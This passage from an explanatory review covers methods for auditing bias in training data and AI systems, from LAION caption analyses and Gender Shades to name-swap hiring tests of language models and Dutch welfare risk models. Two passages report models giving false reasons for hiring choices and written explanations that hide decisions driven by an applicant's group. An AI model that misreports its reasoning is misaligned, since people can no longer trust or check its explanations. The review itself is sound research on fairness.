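| Information given to raters | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
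|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Because the tweets were the same, the information must have changed the ratings. The fall from 26.9% to 23.2% was not statistically significant, but the other differences were. Raters may have realized that they had misread the dialect, or they may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. The experiment can't separate these explanations. About 75% of the raters were White.

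The choice of raters matters too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compares people's toxicity ratings with their beliefs and identities. It also tests Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector from a Google sister company. For anti-Black language, the detector's scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low.

### Counting the words near each group

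Counting words is an easy way to look for stereotypes in text that stays in a collection. Dodge and colleagues first put 294,000 questions to a model trained on C4. One type of question asked which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver, without giving any information that indicated the answer. Across 15 ethnicities, the model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab".

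The researchers then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This gap of 7.5 points was only 4.5 points in New York Times articles and absent from Al Jazeera articles, so a developer's choice of sources could change what a model learns. The researchers note that they have not shown that the word counts caused the model's answers. The counts also ignore meaning, so a paragraph that condemns an attack on Arabs adds many negative words to the count for "Arab".

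Counts can still correct assumptions about a source. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that a small collection meant to resemble the language children encounter had a higher rate of toxic and hateful sentences than the text used to train BERT, an older language model.

### Hateful captions in the LAION sets

LAION, a German non-profit, published the best-known public collections of captioned images. The captions are mostly alt-text, the description that a website attaches to an image. LAION-400M has about 400 million image-caption pairs, and later versions have billions. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M soon after its release and found pornography and malign stereotypes in it.

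Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Into the LAION's Den* whether a larger dataset contains a smaller share of hateful text. They scored 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from its successor, LAION-2B-en, using software that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The share of captions rated as probably hateful rose from 0.298% in LAION-400M to 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, an increase of 15%, or at least 12% after allowing for sampling error.

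The level of hate did rise by this measure, but the dataset's size may not be the reason, because LAION had also relaxed its rule for how closely a caption must match its image. The level itself is less certain than the rise. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless captions, errors would account for about a third of its flags in the smaller set.

The effect of dataset size on models seems to vary. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested models that match photographs of faces with labels. A model trained on the smaller dataset labelled 14% of Black men's faces "criminal", while one trained on the larger dataset did so for 77.4%. In a 2024 follow-up, Birhane and other researchers found the opposite change in some smaller models.

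### Labelling every person in 400 million images

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, didn't rely on a sample. They labelled the people in the whole set that they could still download, in four steps:

1. Software drew 277 million boxes around people, and the researchers discarded boxes too small to judge, which left 200 million.
2. Three general vision models guessed the gender and the race or ethnicity of the people in a sample of boxes.
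3. The researchers kept mainly the boxes on which all three models agreed, and used them to train two faster classifiers.
4. Those classifiers labelled all 200 million boxes.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The researchers then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared in these images 57% more often than their share of the whole set would predict. By the same measure, people who looked Black appeared 51% more often, people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often, and people who looked White 22% less often. The count does not separate suspects from victims, police officers or actors in crime films, but a model that learns from these images and captions may not distinguish them well either.

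Girrbach and colleagues also used the labels to compare the data directly with models. For each of about 2,300 words for social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in images with that word in the caption, using only images that showed only women or only men. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated each word with women or men. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they requested 100 pictures for each word and counted the women.

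A straight line fitted to the word counts explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test images, and about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not White.

These percentages measure how well the data predict which words lean more towards women or men, not how much of a model's bias the data caused. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the training images for three jobs, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the generated ones. The data would explain 100% of the variation, even though the model had tripled every imbalance. Proving that the data caused the bias would require changing the images and training a new model, which the researchers did not do. The Stable Diffusion models also learned from a larger LAION set than the one the researchers labelled.

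### Errors and objections in labelling people

Automatic labelling can introduce more error than sampling. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) randomly sampled about a million image links from LAION's largest collection. More than half of the links failed, but the rest yielded 79,902 usable faces, enough to keep the sampling error to about half a percentage point. The estimated share of male faces was 57% to 61% with one labelling tool and above 70% with another. The tools also gave conflicting results on whether Black women were underrepresented.

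Both tools found more men than women, but they could be making the same error. A tool that labelled every man correctly and mistook one woman in five for a man would report 60% men in a balanced set. The tools' accuracy also differs by race. On its own benchmark, one of them correctly identified the race of 93.7% of White people but only 75.4% of others.

People also disagree when they label race in images. Two people labelled 648 of Girrbach and colleagues' images by race or ethnicity, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier (0.654 and 0.638 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A more accurate classifier can't resolve disagreements between careful human labellers.

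Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, argue that guessing someone's race or gender from a photograph can entrench stereotypes and cause psychological harm when the guess is wrong. Girrbach and colleagues accept that their labels record only appearance and leave out non-binary people. They respond that models learn stereotypes from appearance, so studying those stereotypes requires labelling appearance. This is a good reason to publish totals for groups, but a weaker one for sharing a label for each person, which someone could use for surveillance. Girrbach and colleagues release the individual labels only on request and under conditions.

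### From Gender Shades to consent-based images

If developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can still test the finished model on their own images. *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, is the best-known early example. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and used them to test programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Such errors had been hard to notice because about 80% or more of the people in two of the main existing test sets had lighter skin.

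In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Also in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as White faces, although some of the most accurate programs had much smaller differences.

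Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI built a more recent test set, FHIBE, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave informed consent, could withdraw their images later, and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage.

Researchers used FHIBE to test three face-matching models and found that they were less accurate for people who use "she". They traced the difference to hairstyles, which varied more in that group. A developer could therefore make the models less sensitive to changes in hairstyle, instead of collecting more photographs of women. The researchers also asked BLIP-2, a general model that answers questions about images, what crime the person in a picture had committed. It gave toxic answers more often when the person pictured had African or Asian ancestry.

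Even careful tests can conflict. Models that detect people in images did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, an older test set. Xiang and colleagues found that poses and partly hidden bodies explained much of this conflict. In one model, the difference by skin tone disappeared among people whose bodies were mostly visible. FHIBE also has few images of narrowly defined groups, with a median of nine per group when people are divided by age, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone together.

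Collecting and checking the images cost about $758,000, or $74 per published image, excluding staff time. Collection alone cost $10.75 per image, and at that price a set as large as LAION-400M would cost more than $4 billion. Collecting images with consent on these terms is therefore realistic for testing models but not yet for training them.

### Tracing an output back to its training examples

If a language model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she", an auditor might want to know which documents caused this. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the tendency changes. Testing every document in C4 this way would take 365 million training runs.

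Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining. Let f be a measure of the bias, such as the model's probability of "she" minus its probability of "he". If the training data has n documents, then removing document z changes f by roughly

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on z would change with small changes to its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. H describes how sharply the error on the whole dataset rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, and ∇f describes how the parameters affect the bias. The simplest possible model is an average. If 100 ratings average 50 and one of them is 90, the formula predicts that removing the 90 will lower the average by 0.400, close to the true change of 0.404.

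The method has worked well on simple language models. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues studied models that represent each word as a list of numbers. They predicted which Wikipedia and New York Times articles contributed most to gender bias. When they removed those articles and trained the models again, the bias changed almost as predicted.

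The calculation is much harder for larger models. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so it would have a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters, and researchers must approximate it. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that the estimates are fragile in deep neural networks and depend on details such as the network's depth. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an improved approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they could search only part of the training data for each output.

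Other methods balance computation and accuracy differently. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023, compresses the calculation and averages it over a handful of trained models, where comparable earlier methods needed thousands. Researchers test such methods by training many models on random parts of the data and checking whether the method predicted the differences between the models. In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote that existing estimates for large models often correlate only weakly with the true effects of the training data. Their own method, MAGIC, is close to exact in their tests, but it has to work back through the whole training run for each output it explains.

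Stereotypes are also difficult to trace. A model may have learned to link nurses with women through millions of sentences, each with almost no influence and most of them harmless alone. A list of the ten most influential documents would then explain very little, and deleting them would barely change the model. Attribution is more useful when a bias comes from a small, identifiable source, such as one website or one batch of ratings.

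All of these methods need the training data and the model's parameters, so in practice only the developer can use them on a secret model. An outside auditor can usually only send the finished system test cases and compare its answers.

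## Experiments that change only the applicant's group

An auditor can test a finished model from outside by submitting two applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, such as the name, and checking whether the answers differ. Social scientists call this a correspondence test and used it on human decision makers for decades before anyone tried it on language models.

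### From employers to language models

In the best-known test of employers, reported in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with distinctively White names, such as Emily, drew about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha. The callback rate was 6.5% for the Black names and about 3.2 percentage points higher for the White names. In 2022 Patrick Kline and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 percentage points in an experiment with more than 83,000 applications.

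Random assignment matters because real applicants from two groups may differ in their qualifications. A company that calls back fewer Black applicants might have received weaker applications from them, but this can't explain a gap in callbacks between names that researchers assigned at random. The method also works for characteristics other than race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of nearly all such experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that older applicants and applicants with disabilities faced discrimination at least as severe as what ethnic minorities faced.

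Language models are easier to test than employers. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, but a researcher can send a model both copies in separate requests. A typical test has five steps:

1. Take a real or invented application and remove the name and other clues to the applicant's group.
2. Make copies that differ only in a cue, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated race.
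3. Ask the model the same question about each copy, or ask it to rank several copies.
4. Repeat this with many applications, jobs and names, so that one unusual name can't decide the result.
5. Compare the groups' average scores, or count the pairs in which the two copies got different answers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, provide a simple example (an LLM is a large language model). They made 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real US job postings. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers asked each model to say yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant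 in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would split about evenly, with about 698 on each side. Chance would rarely move either count more than about 40 from 698, but here each count is 255 away.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all applicants, so its acceptance rates were roughly 92% for White names and 90% for Black names. The Black-to-White ratio of 98% easily passes the four-fifths rule, whereas the ratio in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment was about 67%. But the model rejected about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones, so a Black-named applicant was about a quarter more likely to be rejected. An employer with many applicants per job would not accept 91% of them, and this test doesn't show how large the gap would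 be if the model had to be selective.

### Results from earlier models

Most of the well-known tests used models that companies have since replaced, so these tests are now mainly useful for showing how much results depend on the model and the method.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write short cases for 70 decisions, including loans, job offers, parole and organ transplants. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which gave 9,450 questions. For each question they recorded p, the model's probability of answering yes, and converted it to log odds:

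log odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

They then compared each group's log odds with those of a 60-year-old white man. A difference of 1 would raise a 50% chance of approval to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-White groups, and was less favourable to people over 60. When names replaced the explicit labels, the preferences by race became much smaller, and the preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

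Simple instructions removed most of the differences. In one test, the model was told that the law did not allow it to consider protected characteristics and was asked to decide as if it had never seen them. This cut the average difference to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. The new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the instruction hadn't made the model answer at random.

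Tamkin and colleagues used invented cases, but Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. To check whether the models were responding to the district's diverse student body, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with the name of a mostly White district in West Virginia, and found the same pattern.

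Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a very different pattern in three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. A recruiter could use one to find the résumés most similar to a job description. The researchers put 120 names on 554 résumés and checked whether the most similar résumés came equally from each group. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in only 11.1%. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they show how often the models favoured a group, but not by how much.

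Looking at race and gender separately can hide a penalty. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined the two together in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. The researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), describes a later version in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The table shows how GPT-3.5 scored each group compared with White men.

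| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 |
| White | +0.223 | 0 |

If equal numbers of men and women applied, the average score would be 0.04 points above that of White men for Black applicants and 0.11 points above it for White applicants. The racial gap would be only 0.07 points, because the model scored Black women higher than White women but Black men lower than White men. All five models favoured women, and most of them scored Black men below White men. The differences are tiny on a scale of 100, but they can change who is accepted, because many applicants score close to the cutoff wherever it is set. If an employer accepted only scores of at least 80, GPT-3.5's biases would lower a Black man's chance of acceptance by 1.4 percentage points and raise a Black woman's by 1.7.

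### Dialect as a cue

People also reveal their background in how they write and speak. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

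The same models were much more positive when a question mentioned Black people openly. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, did not remove the prejudice against the dialect. Tests that use only names or labels could miss this prejudice, since a model might rate "Black applicant" favorably and still penalize an applicant's grammar. The finding resembles the earlier result that human raters were more likely to call tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

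The experiment does not show how much dialect would matter in ordinary hiring. The models were given only a short text, whereas a recruiter would also have the applicant's qualifications. Applicants also usually write résumés in a standard style. The risk seems greater for software that scores interview transcripts, like the ones in the Texas applications.

### Adding the details of a real job

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that simple instructions not to discriminate can fail when the prompt includes realistic hiring details. In simple tests, models given these instructions had almost no racial or gender gap. The researchers then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some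 tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The racial gap for one open model, Mistral Small, went from 2 points to 11. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted an obvious possible cause, the diversity language on the careers page of Meta, one of the companies.

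Reading a model's explanations did not help to find the bias. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4, changing the applicant's apparent group reversed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who checked the explanations would probably have found nothing wrong, since each could look reasonable when it wasn't compared with the explanation for the other version of the résumé.

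Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the model. At each stage of its calculations, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers found a direction u in these numbers along which texts about Black and White people differed, and likewise for men and women. They then edited the numbers while the model was running:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the text's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averaged 4 and the other 2, the edit would move every applicant to 3. After the edit, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only cue to an applicant's group was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network. It reduced the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also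 requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most employers don't have.

The simulations had limits too. They generally left out detailed job descriptions, which any real recruiter would use.

### Tests of models from 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, including four from 2026. The table shows eight of them. A positive gap means the model accepted applicants with White names, or men, more often.

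| Model | Released | Share accepted | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
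| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias has reversed between generations of models. However, their study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, and Tamkin and colleagues had already found a preference for non-White people in another model from that year. The evidence that newer models rarely favour White names in this kind of test is stronger than the evidence that older ones generally did.

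Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found smaller differences in five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, tested each profile with 40 names, and sent 40,726 requests. Each request asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 comparisons between groups that they had planned in advance was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated Black-named applicants 0.047 points higher than White-named ones, which is at most a very small advantage.

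A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.5 positions as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.1 or less from zero. For hiring, they collected more rankings and could rule out a penalty as large as one that an earlier study had reported. They could not rule out a penalty that large for lending or triage.

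These results don't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts short. Adding an employer's instructions and company description might reveal larger gaps in the newer models too. An employer can find out only by testing the exact prompt it plans to use.

### Why the results conflict

Even tests of the same model can give different results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two studies of one version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found none but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

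The form of the question may be one reason. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests how models distribute charitable aid. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, its results show that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. However, their rankings allowed ties, and they acknowledge that forcing a model to choose might produce part of the effect.

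Ranking creates its own problems. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates gained 0.11 positions just from being first on the list, an effect about as large as any difference between groups, or larger. When the four candidates had identical profiles, the models returned a tie every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked afterward about the purpose of these requests, the models described them as fairness tests 89% of the time. A tie between obviously identical profiles is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants. To avoid this problem, the researchers mixed candidates of different quality and gave each group an equal share of strong and weak profiles.

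The same model can also favour different groups in different tasks. GPT-4o-mini accepted women slightly more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test. But when Keita and colleagues asked it to act as a recruiter and estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, its estimates were $899 higher on average for the male versions. Part of that difference comes from wording, because the researchers had also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". In a separate experiment with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter. An employer who looked only at a model's interview decisions could conclude that it favours women and overlook a bias in the salaries it suggests.

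The type of job matters too. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between equally qualified candidates. Overall, the models chose White men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even. For a sales job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed. Results for hiring also may not apply to lending. In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, Bowen and colleagues report that language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones.

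Several researchers suspect that training intended to reduce bias has overcorrected it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that this explains why the models they tested favored women and non-White applicants. Overcorrection would fit the contrast with Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models. Developers built these on a general language model, and the further training that Wilson and Caliskan describe was for tasks such as matching texts, not for reducing bias. But embedding models differ from chatbots in many other ways, so the contrast is weak evidence.

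A first name can suggest an applicant's age, social class or country of birth as well as race and gender, so a gap between two sets of names may partly reflect these other traits. Some names are also much more common than others in the text that models learn from. Wilson and Caliskan found that changing how names were matched by frequency could change whether the models favoured Black or White names in most tests. Shortening the résumés, which gave the name more weight, increased the number of biased results by 22.2%.

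Adding a version of the application with no name helps to interpret a gap between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model rated an underqualified résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Comparing only the versions with names would not have shown this.

### Can race be changed on its own?

Correspondence tests are usually described as changing an applicant's race or sex and keeping everything else the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that this is impossible. In a 2019 article, Kohler-Hausmann objected to treating race as a separate property that could be switched while the rest of a person's life stayed the same. On her view, being Black in the United States partly consists of a position in society, including how other people treat a person and interpret that person's history. An experiment therefore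 could not change a Black applicant's race to White and leave the applicant otherwise the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a related argument about sex in 2020. Statistical models of discrimination often treat a person's interests, occupation or career history as effects of sex, which an analyst can hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of these features are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. Deciding which of them to hold fixed then requires a view about what sex is and which differences in treatment are unfair, and that view can't be derived from the data.

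It is hard to change only the applicant's group in a résumé that mentions the presidency of a Black students' association. A researcher making a White version could delete the line, but then the applicant would have less leadership experience. Changing it to a White students' association would make the applicant look like a political extremist, and a general students' association would be a different achievement. Keita and colleagues faced a similar problem when they added affiliations to their résumés. For White applicants, they chose a university alumni network and volunteer mentoring. Four models asked to identify the applicant's group recognized the Black versions almost every time, but the White versions in only 8% of answers. In most of the other answers about the White versions, the models answered that they couldn't tell.

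Defenders of the method make the more modest claim that it measures the effect of perceived race. In 2011 D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued that researchers can study this effect because they can control when and how a decision maker learns of a person's race. Researchers can randomly assign names, though not race itself. Keita and colleagues likewise describe their results as responses to a set of cues.

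This reply seems right about what the experiments measure. GPT-3.5-turbo did accept fewer applicants with Black names, whatever the correct account of race. But whether this counts as racial discrimination still depends on what the name conveys and why it should not affect the decision. This is rarely controversial when only the name changes, since employers have almost no good reason to care about names. Colleges, dialects and career breaks are harder cases, and Kohler-Hausmann's objection matters most for them, because an employer might say they are relevant to the job.

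### From a gap to its cause and consequences

A correspondence test shows that a cue changed the answer, but it can't show how the model came to respond that way. Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible causes of Claude 2.0's preferences. The people who rated its answers during training may have had different views from the average American voter, or the model may have applied examples meant to counter racism and sexism too broadly. To find out, a developer would have to train versions of the model with different data or feedback and test each one, which is expensive.

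Passing the test is also weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. If software deleted every name before a model read the applications, changing the names would have no effect and the system would pass. It could still reject one group more often because of proxies. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the Texas applications and found that the groups' selection rates barely changed. A simple model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

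A system can treat groups alike and still be bad at choosing people. Castleman and colleagues tested for this by giving one of two candidates extra qualifications for the job. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83% to 90% of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% to 50%. In most of the errors, the model refused to choose. When the candidates were equally qualified, some models chose one anyway and gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar.

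The effect on real applicants depends on how an employer uses the model's answers. An and colleagues estimated that the preferences they found could affect about 150,000 Black men in the US labour force, even if employers used the tools only for entry-level jobs. The estimate assumes that employers use a model like GPT-3.5 with a cutoff of 80 points. Actual systems may combine a model's score with other filters, and vendors such as Workday, which faces a lawsuit over its screening software, do not usually let outsiders test their systems. Recruiters may follow or overrule a biased recommendation. Measuring the final effect requires records of who applied and what happened to them.

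## Audits of government systems in use

Outsiders have obtained records showing some of what happened to real people under a few welfare systems, most of them Dutch. These systems score benefit claimants by the risk that something in their case is wrong, so a false positive is an investigation of someone who did nothing wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands refunds part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so some parents have to pay money back. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications.

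Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, drawing on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and on parliamentary documents. The tax authorities developed it by comparing past applications they had classified as correct or incorrect. It scored applications on several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship. The system approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, who was not told the reasons for the scores. Payments to the selected parents stopped while officials investigated.

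A missing signature was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim everything a parent had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some families lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called this an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

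The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This is unconvincing, because a score that depends on whether someone is Dutch depends partly on nationality. Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

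Amnesty did not have the applicants' records, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed them. The institute's account, published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, says that the tax authorities took about five months to provide the first data. Investigators had to work inside the authorities' own computer systems. They compared parents of Dutch and foreign descent who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018, using odds ratios:

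odds ratio = (selected / not selected, foreign descent) ÷ (selected / not selected, Dutch descent)

| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a rule for large allowances with high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Selection by CAF, an anti-fraud programme | 16.10 | cancelled |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported the first figure, an odds ratio of 8.39, as "eight times more likely". That is about right only if the model selected a small share of parents. If it selected 1% of parents of Dutch descent, it would have selected 7.8% of other parents. If it selected 10% of parents of Dutch descent, it would have selected 48% of the others, which is less than five times the rate.

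The institute concluded that there was a presumption of indirect discrimination, so the tax authorities would have to prove that they had not discriminated in each case the institute examined. The odds ratios can't show how much of the gap came from the citizenship question, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and the model used dozens of other factors. The largest gap was in CAF, so removing the model would not have ended the unequal treatment. A second parliamentary inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they regard people's constitutional rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

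### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year, sometimes visiting their homes, where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how they got the material. Rotterdam released the code, the list of 315 variables and, after long negotiations, the model itself. It refused to release the training data and sent charts summarizing each variable instead. The city had accidentally left the actual records, without names, in the code behind the charts.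 The records did not include the labels showing which people the city had found breaking the rules.

The journalists measured bias in two ways. First, they compared how often the model gave real groups, such as parents and non-parents, a score in the top 10%. Then they isolated each characteristic, much as a correspondence test does. For sex, they made two copies of the data, one with everyone listed as a man and one with everyone listed as a woman, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to be in the high-risk group.

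Using both methods helped separate the effect of a characteristic from the effects of traits that often accompany it. Parents appeared in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the journalists made everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents had in common. Language had a large effect of its own. The model was 2.2 times as likely to flag people when their records showed poor Dutch as when the same people's records showed good Dutch. It had no variable for ethnicity, but about 20 related to language.

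The records also showed basic faults in the data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED story, reports that the city trained the model on data from 12,707 people it had previously investigated. Only 52 of them were under 27, although a representative set would have included about 880, yet being young raised the risk score more than any other factor. The model treated any comment in one field of a caseworker's notes as a 1 and an empty field as a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

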